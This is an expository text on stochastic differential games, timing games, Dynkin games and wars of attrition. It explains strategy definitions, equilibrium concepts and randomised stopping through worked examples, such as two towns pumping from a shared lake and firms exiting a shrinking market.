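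Fictitious play can also approach an equilibrium step by step. Each player finds the best response to the others' latest rules, everyone updates, and the process repeats. Suppose the players in the last example have an unlimited horizon and no noise, and each first assumes that the other does nothing. They then push at rates of 1, 0.414, 0.668, 0.534, 0.599 and so on times X, and the distance from the equilibrium value of 0.577 roughly halves each time. Andersson and colleagues prove convergence at a geometric rate for a wider class of games with a fixed end date, for instance if the horizon is short enough. They confirm the rate numerically in a model of lending between banks, with 2 and with 20 players.

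## What a strategy is in a stochastic differential game

The equation dX = b(X, u, v) dt + σ(X, u, v) dW determines how the state moves once Adele has chosen her actions u and Ben his actions v. It doesn't specify what they observe before acting or how quickly one can respond to the other. Games with the same equation can therefore differ if they make different assumptions about observation and response.

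*Zero-sum path-dependent stochastic differential games in weak formulation* (Possamaï, Touzi and Zhang, 2018) adapts an example by Rainer Buckdahn that shows how much can change. Adele and Ben both start at zero on a line. Each can move at a speed of at most 1 in either direction, and independent Brownian noise also moves each of them. At date T, Adele pays Ben the square of the distance between them. The Isaacs condition holds, so one might expect the game to have a value.

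Suppose that a player's actions can depend on the noise but not on what the other player does. If Ben commits to a plan first and Adele knows it, she can copy it, so only the noise separates them and their average squared distance is 2T. If Adele commits first, Ben can calculate her average final position and move at full speed to the opposite side of zero. The average gap is then at least T, so the average squared distance is at least T². With T = 10, the lower value is at most 20 and the upper value is at least 100, so the game has no value.

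If both players can now see both positions, Adele runs towards Ben and Ben runs away from her. Their speeds cancel, and the game has a value of 2T, or 20. Ben can't exploit her plan as he did before, because her average final position now depends on where he goes.

### Schedules and rules

An open-loop control gives a player's actions as a function of time, or of time and the noise. A feedback rule gives them as a function of time and the current state. In nonzero-sum games, the two can lead to different equilibria.

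Suppose that Adele and Ben run the pumps of two towns on a shared lake. The water stands X above its target level, and the towns pump it out at the rates a and b, so

dX = −(a + b) dt + σ dW,

where the noise is rain and evaporation. Over one year, each town bears a running cost of X² plus the square of its own pumping rate. This is the game from the previous section in which both players want the state near zero. In its feedback equilibrium, each town initially pumps at 0.542 times the current level.

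For the open-loop equilibrium, let the level start at 1 and leave out the rain. If Ben's schedule is fixed, any water that Adele leaves in the lake stays there for the rest of the year. She therefore pumps until the marginal cost of pumping, 2a(t), equals the integral of 2X from t to the end of the year. Ben does the same. Together with the equation for the level, this gives X″ = 2X, and hence

X(t) = cosh(√2(1 − t)) / cosh √2.

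| | Each town's initial pumping rate | Level after a year | Cost to each town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback equilibrium | 0.542 | 0.490 | 0.542 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | 0.628 | 0.459 | 0.524 |
| Joint optimum | 0.964 | 0.266 | 0.482 |

In the feedback equilibrium, Adele and Ben each know that the other pumps more when the level is higher. If Adele leaves some water in the lake, Ben will remove part of it at his own expense, so she pumps less. Ben reasons the same way, so both pump less and end up worse off than they would with fixed schedules.

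Rain can reverse this ranking. If schedules depend only on time, they cannot respond to a wet spring, and the noise adds 0.5σ² to each town's expected cost, compared with 0.357σ² in the feedback equilibrium. Both towns prefer the feedback equilibrium once σ exceeds about 0.36.

*Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025) calls the open-loop equilibrium weakly time-consistent and the feedback equilibrium strongly time-consistent. In the open-loop equilibrium, neither town wants to change the rest of its schedule as long as the level follows the forecast, but both would want to after an unexpected storm. The feedback rules remain best replies to each other at every level.

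*A cartel-fringe model in a nonrenewable resource economy with many fringe firms* (2025) notes that critics often call open-loop equilibria unrealistic for this reason. In its model of a cartel competing with a continuum of small firms, however, both kinds of equilibrium lead to the same extraction. A single small firm has no effect on the deposit it shares with the others, so it cannot expect them to react to its extraction.

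Two pumping schedules always determine one path for the level, but two feedback rules may not. Suppose there is no rain and the level starts on target. Each town pumps water out at a rate of 1 if the level is on or above target, and pumps it in at the same rate if the level is below. No path fits these rules, because the level cannot stay on target while both towns pump out, and it cannot fall below target while both pump in. If each town instead pumps in when the level is above target, pumps out when it is below, and does nothing when it is exactly on target, infinitely many paths fit, because the level can stay on target for any length of time and then rise or fall.

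In both cases, constant noise ensures that each pair of rules determines a single probability law for the level. This is not true of every random game. In *Approximate solutions of continuous-time stochastic games*, Averboukh (2018) allows the state to jump and the players to react to its whole path. A pair of strategies can then generate several random motions, so Averboukh gives each pair an upper and a lower outcome and judges each player by the less favourable one. If the players observe the state only on a finite list of dates, their strategies always generate at least one motion.

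### Reacting to a rival's actions

A nonanticipative strategy maps each possible control of the rival to a control of one's own. If two of Ben's controls agree up to time t, Adele's responses to them must also agree up to time t. She can still react to what he is doing at time t.

Fleming and Souganidis let one player use such a strategy while the other uses an ordinary control. If Adele has the strategy, Ben's control determines hers, so it is always clear which actions they take. But the player with the strategy has an advantage, worth 4 per unit of time in the earlier game with the payment (u − v)².

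Fleming and Souganidis give the strategy to Ben in the definition of the upper value and to Adele in the definition of the lower value. As Possamaï and colleagues point out, it isn't clear in advance which value is larger. The two coincide under the Isaacs condition and some technical assumptions, so the asymmetry causes no problem in calculating the value. But it makes saddle points awkward, because each player has a strategy in one definition and only a control in the other. The approach is still used, for instance in *Minimax solutions of path-dependent Hamilton–Jacobi equations under weakened assumptions* (2026), which studies games where the motion of the state depends on its past.

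Giving both players strategies does not by itself remedy this, because a pair of strategies may be consistent with no pair of controls or with many. If Adele copies Ben's action and Ben does the opposite of hers, no pair of controls is consistent with both strategies. If they copy each other, any control is consistent as long as both use it. Forbidding reactions to the current instant does not guarantee a unique outcome either. Suppose each player plays 1 once the other has already played 1 for some length of time, however short. They can then switch together at any date, as with the follower's plan.

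Cardaliaguet and Rainer therefore require a delay. For each strategy there must be some δ > 0 such that if two of Ben's possible action paths agree up to time t, Adele's responses to them agree up to t + δ. Neither player can react during the first δ units of time, so their actions are determined one interval at a time, much as they are under inertia.

With a delay, the game between the copier and the contrarian has a solution. If both start with 1, their actions in successive intervals (the copier's first) are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1), and then the cycle repeats. As the delay shrinks, they switch ever faster, and their controls do not converge.

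The delay takes several forms. *On a continuous time game with incomplete information*, *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, and Cardaliaguet and Rainer (2018) replace δ with a finite list of dates. Between one date and the next, a player's actions can depend only on what the rival did before the earlier date. *Nash equilibrium payoffs for stochastic differential games with jumps* (2011) allows the dates to be stopping times and lets both players of a nonzero-sum game use delayed strategies.

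As with inertia, there may be no best delay. In most differential games this matters little, because the state hardly moves during a short delay. But it is one reason there is no general theorem that saddle points exist in delayed strategies, even though Adele and Ben now have the same kinds of plan.

### Seeing the noise and seeing the state

In a stochastic differential game, even an ordinary control is a contingent plan. Ben might pump hard in summer if the spring was wet and rest if it was dry. A strategy in the sense of Fleming and Souganidis depends on this entire plan, so after a wet spring, Adele's pumping could depend on what Ben would have done after a dry one. Cardaliaguet and Rainer object that she never observes this. Their pathwise strategies depend only on the actions Ben takes and the noise that occurs.

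In an earlier paper they had let players respond to the path of the state instead of the noise. The delay still guaranteed a unique pair of controls, but there was a gap in the proof that a small change in the starting state changes the value only slightly. A strategy can respond abruptly to the lake's level, so two almost identical starting levels might lead to very different pumping. Shifting the strategy along with the starting level does not seem to fix this, since the two paths do not generally stay a constant distance apart. The noise and Ben's actions can be the same for both starting levels, so a strategy that responds to them avoids the problem.

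The players must still be able to work out the state from what they see. Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that the players can, using stochastic integrals constructed one path at a time. Gensbittel and Rainer say this construction depends on an additional assumption of set theory, which they avoid by holding each player's control constant over short intervals with rational endpoints.

If Adele can measure both the rainfall (the noise) and the level of the lake (the state), she can work out how much Ben has pumped. If she sees only the level, she cannot tell whether it rose because Ben pumped less or because it rained more. With σ = 0.5, rain typically moves the level by about 0.026 in a day, while a cut in Ben's pumping from 0.964 to 0.542 raises it by only about 0.001.

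The state can also contain information that the noise does not. Possamaï and colleagues show this with a problem in which Adele is effectively alone. She chooses the volatility a of a state X, between 1 and 2, and her expected cost works out as

E[ ∫ (a − ζ(X))² dt ],

where ζ is a given function of the state. She would like to set a = ζ(X) at all times, which would cost her nothing. But for a certain function ζ, due to Martin Barlow, the equation dX = ζ(X) dW has no solution in which the noise alone determines the state. It does have a weak solution, which means that one can construct a state and a Brownian motion that satisfy the equation together. If Adele's actions must be a function of the noise, she can push her cost as close to zero as she likes but never reach it. If they can be a function of the state, she reaches it.

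### Choosing the odds

In the weak formulation, the set of possible paths is fixed, and the players' actions change only how likely each path is.

Suppose the lake starts on target and σ = 1, so that without pumping the level is a Brownian motion. If the towns together pump out water at a steady rate of 1 for a year, the probability of each path changes by a factor of exp(−X₁ − ½), where X₁ is the level at the end of the year. Paths that end at −1 become about 1.65 times as likely, and those that end at 1 only 0.22 times as likely. On average, the level now ends at −1, as it should. For pumping that varies with time and with the path so far, the factor is

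exp( ∫ λ dX − ½ ∫ λ² dt ), with λ = −(a + b).

The path is given from the start, so nobody has to solve an equation for it. Any two rules therefore determine one probability law, even if they switch abruptly, provided the pumping rates are bounded and the rules are measurable.

Both players use the same kind of rule, so a saddle point is easy to define. In the chase, Adele running towards Ben and Ben running away from her form one. The players do not need to see each other's actions, which is realistic for rivals who have no reason to disclose them. They still respond to each other. Pham and Zhang, in *Two Person Zero-sum Game in Weak Formulation and Path Dependent Bellman-Isaacs Equation*, explain that a rule based on the state is in effect a strategy against the rival. If Ben pumps less, high levels become more likely, and Adele pumps more.

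Changing the odds in this way does not work if the players also control the volatility. One can compute the volatility from any stretch of a path, however short, so paths with a volatility of 2 have probability zero when the volatility is 1, and multiplying by a factor leaves that probability at zero. Pham and Zhang let the players choose among probability laws directly, but allow them only finitely many actions and finitely many dates for switching between actions. They prove that the game has a value if the Isaacs condition holds and the value equation has a unique solution, but they find only approximate saddle points.

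Possamaï and colleagues drop the restriction to such simple rules. A pair of rules may then have several probability laws or none. If there are several, the upper value uses the one worst for Adele, and the lower value the one worst for Ben. They give conditions under which the two values are equal and a way to recognise saddle points, but they make stricter assumptions about the drift and volatility than some earlier work does.

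### A separate game for every starting point

All these definitions let one calculate the payoffs of a pair of strategies from any starting time and state. Rapsch calls this a stacked strategic form, because each starting state has its own strategic form, like the table for the card game. In equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone, whatever the starting state.

For many purposes this is enough. The value equation uses only the payoffs from each time and state. In zero-sum games that satisfy the Isaacs condition and some technical assumptions, Possamaï and colleagues report the same value for nonanticipative strategies against controls, for delayed strategies and for simple feedback rules. Anyone who wants only that value has little reason to ask how the players revise their plans.

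But a stack of tables does not describe the points at which they could do so. A game tree specifies what Adele knows at a given point and what she can do there. The stack shows only what she could achieve if a new game began in the current state. The decision times of a differential game are not well-ordered, so one cannot fill this gap simply by attaching a well-posed extensive form.

In the lake example, there is an open-loop equilibrium for every starting level and date, and with a year to go each town begins by pumping at 0.628 times the level. Suppose the towns can reconsider at any moment, and always start the open-loop equilibrium for the current level. Without rain, they pump exactly as they would have under the original schedules. But they are now following feedback rules, and these rules are not in equilibrium. Ben can reduce his cost from 0.524 to 0.522 by initially pumping about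 a sixth less, because Adele will make up for part of the difference. Whether 0.628 is an equilibrium rate therefore depends on whether the towns have committed themselves, even though the table of rates for each starting point is the same in both cases.

A second difficulty arises when players care how the state came about. Leaving out the rain again, suppose the towns agree to pump at the jointly optimal rates, and to return to the feedback equilibrium for good once either detects a breach, which takes a day. If Ben breaks the agreement at the start, he gains only about 0.001 from the day of free-riding, but his cost for the year rises from 0.482 to about 0.541. The agreement is an approximate equilibrium because breaking it helps only in about the last week, and then very little.

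The pumping these plans call for depends on whether there has been a breach, not just on the date and level. The modeller can account for this by adding a record of past breaches to the state, but then has to decide what the towns can detect and when they can respond, which an extensive form would have specified. If rain also affected the level and the towns could observe only the level, a day's breach would be almost impossible to detect, and the agreement would need a different kind of threat.

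The omission is therefore most serious when players can make threats, or when it is unclear whether they can commit themselves. It is also serious when a reaction within an instant changes the payoffs. For example, a firm that enters a market a moment after its rival may make no profit, whereas a moment's delay in pumping hardly changes the level of the lake.

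## Timing games and randomised stopping

In a timing game, each player decides only when to stop, and the game ends as soon as anyone does. Stopping can mean entering a market, leaving one or firing a gun in a duel. Until somebody stops, the players can react only to chance events, so a pure strategy is a stopping time. Given the chance events, any two stopping times determine exactly one outcome. The problem with the follower's plan and similar plans therefore doesn't arise here, but the game may still have no equilibrium.

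Suppose Adele plans to stop at τ and Ben at σ. If she stops alone at time t, she gets the leader's payoff L_t. If Ben stops alone, she gets the follower's payoff F_t, and if they stop together, she gets M_t. All three can depend on chance events up to t. As Riedel and Steg write it, her expected payoff is

E[ L_τ 1{τ < σ} + F_σ 1{σ < τ} + M_τ 1{τ = σ} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Ben has his own L, F and M.

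The follower's payoff can include the value of later decisions. Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, gives the example of two firms in a market that may be too small for both. A firm that leaves keeps the profits it has earned so far, whether or not its rival leaves at the same moment, so L = M. A firm that stays earns monopoly profits until it chooses to leave too, so F is at least L.

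### From attrition to preemption

If F is larger than L, each player would rather the other stopped first, as in a war of attrition. If L is larger than F and M is the smallest of the three, each wants to stop first but not at the same time as the other, as in a preemption game.

One game can change from the first situation to the second. In *Quick or Persistent?*, two coffee shops run the same franchise in one town, and competition leaves them no profit. If either switches to a different franchise, each shop has a monopoly. Suppose switching costs 200,000 dollars, the interest rate is 5 percent and monopoly profits have no trend. If a monopoly in the old franchise earns 50,000 dollars a year, the shop that stays has a business worth F = 1 million dollars.

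If the new franchise would earn 55,000 dollars a year, L is 1.1 million dollars minus the 200,000 dollar cost of switching, or 0.9 million. Each shop then wants the other to switch. If the new franchise would earn 65,000 dollars a year, L is 1.3 million minus the same cost, or 1.1 million, and each shop wants to switch first. If both switch at the same time, neither makes a profit and each loses the 200,000 dollars it spent on switching.

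Both profits fluctuate, so the shops may not know in advance which situation they will face. *Quick or Persistent?* constructs an equilibrium in which at least one shop switches immediately once L exceeds F. While F exceeds L, the shops wait if L is likely to improve enough, and otherwise each switches at a random time. Without noise, one of them would always switch before preemption began, but with noise there is always some chance that neither does.

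Under weak regularity conditions, Steg proves that symmetric timing games have a subgame-perfect equilibrium no matter how the advantage alternates between stopping first and stopping second. The strategies must specify what happens when both players try to stop at the same instant, which requires the extended mixed strategies of preemption theory.

### Dynkin games

Zero-sum timing games are called Dynkin games, after Eugene Dynkin, who introduced them in 1969. In his version, time was discrete and the players could never stop on the same date.

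Suppose Adele pays Ben a_t if he stops first at time t, b_t if she does, and c_t if they stop together. If neither ever stops, she pays nothing. Ben's payoffs L, F and M are a, b and c. Adele wants to pay as little as possible, so if a is less than b, each player would rather the other stopped first.

As in a zero-sum differential game, Ben commits first in the lower value and Adele commits first in the upper value. In 1984 Lepeltier and Maingueneau proved that the two values coincide in pure stopping times if a = c ≤ b at all times and the paths of a and b are right-continuous. Laraki and Solan (2005), in *Stopping Games in Continuous Time*, show that a ≤ c ≤ b is enough. For example, let a = c = −1 and b = 1, so that Ben pays 1 if he stops first or together with Adele, and Adele pays 1 if she stops first. The value is zero, because either player can avoid paying by waiting forever.

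Problems arise if c lies outside this range. Suppose Adele pays Ben 1 if one of them stops first, and nothing if they stop together or never stop. Then a = b = 1 and c = 0.

If Ben commits to a stopping time first, Adele can choose the same one and pay nothing, so the lower value is 0. If Adele commits first, Ben can always avoid her by stopping at time 0 if she plans to stop later and at time 1 otherwise. The upper value is therefore 1, and the game has no value in pure stopping times.

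Now let Ben draw his stopping time uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Whatever Adele does, the chance that she stops at exactly the same moment is zero. The game ends by time 1, and Ben receives 1. He can never receive more, so the value is 1.

On a time grid, Adele has some chance of guessing correctly. If the players can stop on only 99 dates, each has 100 options, including never stopping, and both do best to choose among them with equal probability. They make the same choice one time in a hundred, so the value is 0.99. The value approaches 1 as the number of dates grows, which agrees with the result in continuous time.

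In 2001 Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved that discrete-time Dynkin games have a value when players can randomise. Touzi and Vieille proved in *Continuous-Time Dynkin Games with Mixed Strategies* (2002) that a value also exists in continuous time if the players must stop by a fixed date, c is never larger than b, and a and b satisfy some regularity conditions. Laraki and Solan require only that a and b be right-continuous and that c satisfy a weak measurability condition, without a fixed date or any assumption about which payment is larger.

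Their proof splits the game at the first moment when a is at least as large as b. Before that moment, each player would rather the other stopped, and c does not affect the value. If Ben wants to stop at time t and c is less than a, he hides the exact moment by drawing it at random from a short interval after t. If c is greater than a, he does not need to hide it, because Adele would pay more if she stopped with him.

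Once a is at least b, neither player gains by waiting for the other. The game is then worth whichever of a, b and c lies in the middle. Suppose a = 3 and b = 1:

- If c = 2, both stop at once and Adele pays 2.
- If c = 0, Ben has to hide his stopping time, so Adele can stop before him and pay 1.
- If c = 5, Adele has to hide hers, so Ben can stop before her and receive 3.

Laraki and Solan show that each player can get within any ε of the value with an almost pure strategy. Such a strategy follows an ordinary stopping time but in some cases adds an arbitrarily short random delay.

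### Two ways to randomise

Before play, Ben can draw a number r between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and then follow a stopping time σ_r that depends on r. Alternatively, he can specify G_t, the probability that he has stopped by time t given the chance events so far. G_t can never fall, and it can depend only on information available at time t.

To turn a running probability into a draw, let σ_r be the first time G_t reaches r. Ben has then stopped by time t exactly when r ≤ G_t, which has probability G_t. To turn a draw into a running probability, let G_t be the share of values of r for which σ_r ≤ t.

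For example, suppose a firm leaves a market at a rate of 0.2 per year, but only while the price is below 100. If the price has spent D_t years below 100 by time t, the running probability is 1 − exp(−0.2 D_t). A firm that draws r = 0.5 before play leaves at an ordinary stopping time, the moment when the price has spent about 3.5 years in total below 100.

The two methods give the same payoffs because, on every path of chance events, they give the same probability of having stopped by each moment. Solan, Tsirelson and Vieille (2012) prove the equivalence in discrete time in *Random Stopping Times in Stopping Problems and Stopping Games*. They also include a third description, which gives the probability of stopping on each date if the player has not stopped yet. If Ben stops on dates 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, these conditional probabilities are 1/2, 1/2 and 1. Riedel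 and Steg credit Touzi and Vieille with the corresponding result in continuous time.

Subgame perfection requires a strategy to specify what a player does at every date, even one by which he should already have stopped for certain. A single random draw of a stopping time doesn't specify this, and neither does a single running probability of having stopped. Laraki, Solan and Vieille (2003), in *Continuous-time Games of Timing*, therefore give each player a separate distribution over the remaining times for every possible starting date. As long as the player might not have stopped before a later starting date, the distribution for that date must follow from the earlier ones by Bayes' rule. When payoffs are random, subgames must start at stopping times as well as at fixed dates.

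### Games with only approximate equilibria

Laraki and colleagues study games without noise whose payoffs are continuous, bounded functions of time. They prove that every such two-player game with discounting has a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. According to the version published in 2005, the strategies can also be Markov.

The proof divides time into intervals so short that the payoffs hardly change within each, and works backwards from a distant date. In each interval, at least one simple pattern of play is close to an equilibrium, such as both players stopping immediately, both waiting, or one stopping at a random moment while the other waits. The proof then lets the distant date go to infinity. An ε-equilibrium found this way is also an approximate equilibrium on any sufficiently fine time grid, with a slightly larger ε.

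An exact equilibrium may not exist. Suppose Adele again pays Ben 1 if exactly one of them stops first, but Ben now discounts the future at 5 percent a year. If he stops at a random moment during the first day, he secures at least 0.99986, and a shorter interval brings him closer to 1. An equilibrium would therefore have to give him exactly 1, which requires one player to stop at time zero with certainty while the other waits. Neither case is an equilibrium, because Adele would do better to stop too if Ben were the one stopping, and to wait if she were.

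In another of their examples, no pure equilibrium exists, but players can come close to an equilibrium without randomising. Both players get zero if they stop together. The leader's payoff L equals t until time 1 and then declines. The follower's payoff F is 1/4 until time 1/4, then falls as 1/2 − t until it reaches −1. Stopping second is therefore better before time 1/4, and stopping first is better for some time after it.

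In a pure equilibrium, the players cannot stop at the same moment. Before time 1/2, either would rather be the follower. From then on, either would rather have stopped alone earlier, when L was positive. They cannot stop at different moments either. If the leader stops after time 1/2, F is negative, so the follower gains by stopping too. If the leader stops at time 1/2 or earlier, L is still rising, so the leader gains by waiting a little longer and still stopping first. But if Adele stops at 1/4 and Ben plans to stop at 1/4 + ε, neither can gain more than ε by changing plans.

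With three players, even an approximate equilibrium may not exist. Suppose Clara joins Adele and Ben, and the payoffs are the same at all times:

| Who stops first | Adele | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adele | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clara | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Adele and Ben | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Ben and Clara | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Clara and Adele | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| All three, or nobody ever | 0 | 0 | 0 |

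If the game were certain to end at time zero, at least one player, say Adele, would be certain to stop then. Ben would do better not to stop, whatever Clara did. Clara would therefore stop, to get 0 instead of −1. But then Adele would get −1, when she could get 0 by waiting.

So in equilibrium the game must continue past time zero with positive probability. If it does, each player can get almost 1 by stopping immediately afterwards, before the others are likely to stop. The payoffs add up to zero, so the three players cannot all expect almost 1, and at least one gains by deviating. Laraki and colleagues extend the argument to rule out ε-equilibria for small ε. They note that three-player timing games with constant payoffs do have approximate equilibria in discrete time, where nobody can stop between time zero and the next date.

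### When one player knows how the game will end

Private information can make randomisation necessary even if a ≤ c ≤ b. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium in a Zero-Sum Stopping Game with Asymmetric Foresight* (De Angelis, Hobson and Palczewski, 2026), both players watch a Brownian motion X that starts between 0 and 1. The game ends when a player stops or X reaches 0 or 1. Only Adele, not Ben, knows from the start which of the two values X will reach.

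Adele pays f(X) if she stops first, g(X) if Ben does, and h(X) if they stop together. Typically all three increase with X, and g ≤ h ≤ f, so each player would rather the other stopped first.

If X is going to end at 0, Adele never stops, because the amount she would pay if Ben stopped falls on average over time. If X is going to end at 1, delay is expensive, and she would stop at once if she expected Ben to wait until the end. But she does better to stop only sometimes, when X reaches a new maximum. Each time X reaches a new maximum and she doesn't stop, Ben becomes more confident that X will end at 0. This makes him more willing to stop, and if he does, Adele pays less.

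Suppose X starts at 0.5 and Adele pays X, except that she pays only three quarters of X if Ben stops first. If neither player had foresight, Ben could wait until the end, and the expected payment would be 0.5 whatever Adele did, because X has no trend. When Adele has foresight, the equations of De Angelis and colleagues give a value of about 0.406.

In this equilibrium, if X is going to end at 1, Adele stops immediately with probability 0.375, and she has stopped with probability 0.75m by the time the maximum of X reaches m, provided Ben has not ended the game. If she does not stop at the start, Ben lowers his estimate of the chance that X will end at 1 from 50 to about 38 percent. He stops when X falls to two thirds of its maximum so far.

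These rules form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which means each player's strategy is a best reply given the players' beliefs, and Ben updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule from what he sees and Adele's strategy. In many games with private information, the modeller must also specify what a player would believe after a move that the equilibrium strategies rule out. This is unnecessary here, because any move by Adele that Ben could observe ends the game.

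## Wars of attrition

Adele and Ben fight over a prize worth v to each of them. Fighting costs each of them c per unit of time, and when one quits, the other gets the prize. In the notation of timing games, the player who quits first, at time t, is the leader and gets L = −ct, and the other is the follower and gets F = v − ct. If both quit at the same moment, neither gets the prize, so M = L.

The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to study animal conflicts. Economists have since applied it to price wars, among other things, according to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson, 1988).

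### Quitting at a constant rate

Suppose Ben quits at hazard rate h. If Adele stays for another short interval dt, she loses c dt and gains v with probability h dt. She prefers to stay if hv > c and to quit if hv < c, so she is willing to randomise only if h = c/v. By the same argument, she must quit at rate c/v to keep Ben willing to randomise.

With v = 10 and c = 1, each player quits at a rate of 0.1. The fight therefore ends at a rate of 0.2 and lasts 5 units of time on average. Each player wins half the time, for an expected gain of 5, and spends 5 on average, so the expected payoff is 0, the same as from quitting at the start. Raising the prize to 20 would leave the expected payoff at 0, because the players would fight for twice as long on average.

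The lecture notes *Nonlinear War of Attrition with Complete Information* describe the game as an auction. Each player bids a quitting time, the higher bid wins, and both players pay according to the lower bid. In the symmetric equilibrium, the two players together spend as much as the prize is worth.

Other equilibria favour one player. Ben can quit at time zero with probability q and, if he doesn't, both players quit at a rate of 0.1 from then on. Adele's expected payoff is then 10q and Ben's is 0. Any q from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values* (2023) credits Hendricks and his co-authors with finding that such a continuum can exist even when the players have no private information.

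Ben can quit at a single moment with positive probability only at the start. If he did so at time 3, Adele would not quit at time 3 or just before, because by waiting a little longer she might win. Ben would then be paying to stay just before time 3 with no chance of winning, so he would do better to quit earlier.

Oddly, in the mixed equilibrium, the player who values the prize more tends to quit sooner. Suppose the prize is worth 20 to Adele and 10 to Ben. Ben has to quit at a rate of 0.05 to keep Adele indifferent, and Adele has to quit at a rate of 0.1 to keep Ben indifferent, so Adele wins only one fight in three. It seems more natural for Ben to quit at once, which is also an equilibrium.

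### Leaving a shrinking market

In a stochastic war of attrition, the cost of staying and the value of winning vary randomly over time. Steg analyzes this case for the two firms whose market may be too small for both. Suppose each firm earns revenue of Y million dollars a year and has operating costs of 1 million. Y follows dY = 0.2Y dW, and the interest rate is 4 percent. If one firm leaves, the other's revenue rises to 2Y.

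A firm that expected its rival to stay forever would leave when Y fell to 0.5. It would put up with losses until then because revenue might recover. A monopolist would stay until Y fell to 0.25.

In Steg's symmetric equilibrium, neither firm leaves while Y is above 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, each leaves at a rate equal to its current loss divided by the value of having the market to itself:

| Y | Loss per year (millions) | Value of a monopoly (millions) | Quitting rate per year |
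|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.81 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.68 |

This is the ratio c/v again, except that c and v now change with the market. Each firm's value is the same as if its rival never left, just as Adele and Ben expected no more than they could get by quitting at once.

Steg's theorem does not require Brownian motion. The first step is to calculate the payoff a player could expect by stopping L at the best time if the rival never stopped. This value stays constant on average as long as the player loses nothing by waiting. When waiting lowers the expected payoff, the value falls, and the player quits at a rate equal to the expected fall per unit of time divided by F − L.

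The game also has pure equilibria, in which one firm leaves when Y reaches 0.5 and the other stays until 0.25. When the first firm leaves, the second has a business worth 6.25 million dollars. Which firm leaves first can depend on chance, such as whether revenue took more than a year to fall to 0.5. Steg objects that the firms have to settle their roles before the game begins. A firm can get the better role only by threatening to stay longer than the other, and the model doesn't determine whose threat succeeds.

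As Y approaches 0.25, the quitting rate in the symmetric equilibrium grows without limit. This is not a problem, because a monopoly is worth nothing at 0.25 and both firms can leave together. Above 0.25, the firms leave at the same instant with probability zero. Each firm therefore needs only an ordinary mixed strategy, which is a distribution over stopping times.

In a preemption game the stopping rate also becomes infinite, but there it causes a problem. Suppose L is larger than F and rising at the rate L′. Adele will stop now, instead of waiting for a higher L, only if Ben might stop in the meantime. If Ben stops at rate h, waiting for dt gains her L′ dt but loses her L − F with probability h dt, so h must be at least L′/(L − F). Steg points out that this rate becomes infinite where L equals F, which is where preemption is about to begin. If both players responded by stopping with certainty,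 they would get M, the worst outcome. Extended mixed strategies are designed to handle this case.

### Quitting at a single point

The firms' quitting rates depend only on the current value of Y. In a Markov-perfect equilibrium, all strategies have this property, and no firm can gain from any starting state by switching to another strategy, even one that depends on the past.

An earlier paper by Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (2022), describes every such strategy for a state that follows a diffusion, a continuous random process like Y. A player quits for certain in one set of states. In other states, the player can quit at a rate per unit of time, as the firms do, or at isolated points.

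A diffusion spends no time at any exact level, so a player who quits at a rate of 0.2 per year only when Y = 0.4 would never quit. But once the path reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely often, and its local time measures how much it lingers there. Local time is the limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of the time the path has spent within ε of the level, weighted by the squared volatility and divided by 2ε. A player who quits at a rate a per unit of local time is still in the game with probability exp(−aℓ) when the local time is ℓ. If the state has no trend and starts at the level, the player has quit with probability ad/(1 + ad) by the time the state has moved a distance d away.

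*Mixed Markov-Perfect Equilibria in the Continuous-Time War of Attrition* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2024) constructs a game that has a mixed Markov-perfect equilibrium but no pure one. A state X moves between 0 and 1 without trend, and payoffs are the same at X and 1 − X. The paper gives only general conditions on the payoffs, and the following numbers satisfy them.

Adele does best to quit at X = ½, where she gets 2. If Ben quits first, she gets 3 if he quits at ¼ but only 1 if he quits at ⅓. Ben gets 10 if Adele quits first in the middle of the range. If he quits first, he gets 7.5 at ¼ and at most 7.75, at ⅓.

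If Adele never quits, Ben quits as soon as X reaches ⅓ or ⅔. Adele then gets only 1 by waiting, so she would rather quit at ½. But if she is sure to quit at ½, Ben waits to get 10 and quits only when X is at most ¼ or at least ¾. Adele would then get at least 3 by waiting, so she would rather not quit.

In the mixed equilibrium, Ben quits at the state between ¼ and ⅓ where his quitting gives Adele exactly 2, or at its mirror image. If her payoff falls linearly between ¼ and ⅓, that state is about 0.29. This makes her indifferent between waiting and quitting at ½, the only state where she quits. If Ben's payoff from quitting is 7.69 at 0.29 and rises there with a slope of 3, she quits at a rate of about 1.78 per unit of local time. Starting from ½, she then has a 27 percent chance of quitting before X reaches one of Ben's thresholds. Ben would hold out longer if this chance were higher.

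Without the Markov requirement, the game has a pure Nash equilibrium, but it relies on an empty threat. Ben quits at ⅓ or ⅔. Adele plans to quit in the middle, but if X reaches ⅓ or ⅔ first and Ben fails to quit, she will stay forever. This threat keeps Ben to his plan. It is empty because, if Ben failed to quit and X returned to ½, Adele would get 2 by quitting but only 1 by waiting for Ben to quit at ⅓.

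Décamps and colleagues prove that a Markov-perfect equilibrium in randomised stopping times exists if, in every state, each player does at least as well when the other quits as by quitting. They also need conditions that keep payoffs finite and make discounted payoffs vanish in the long run. Existence proofs usually use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires any average of two best replies to be a best reply. One can average two finite quitting rates, but quitting for certain amounts to an infinite rate, and an average that gives it any weight is also infinite. A gradual change in the weights therefore produces a sudden change in behaviour. Décamps and colleagues instead use a more general fixed-point theorem that doesn't require averages.

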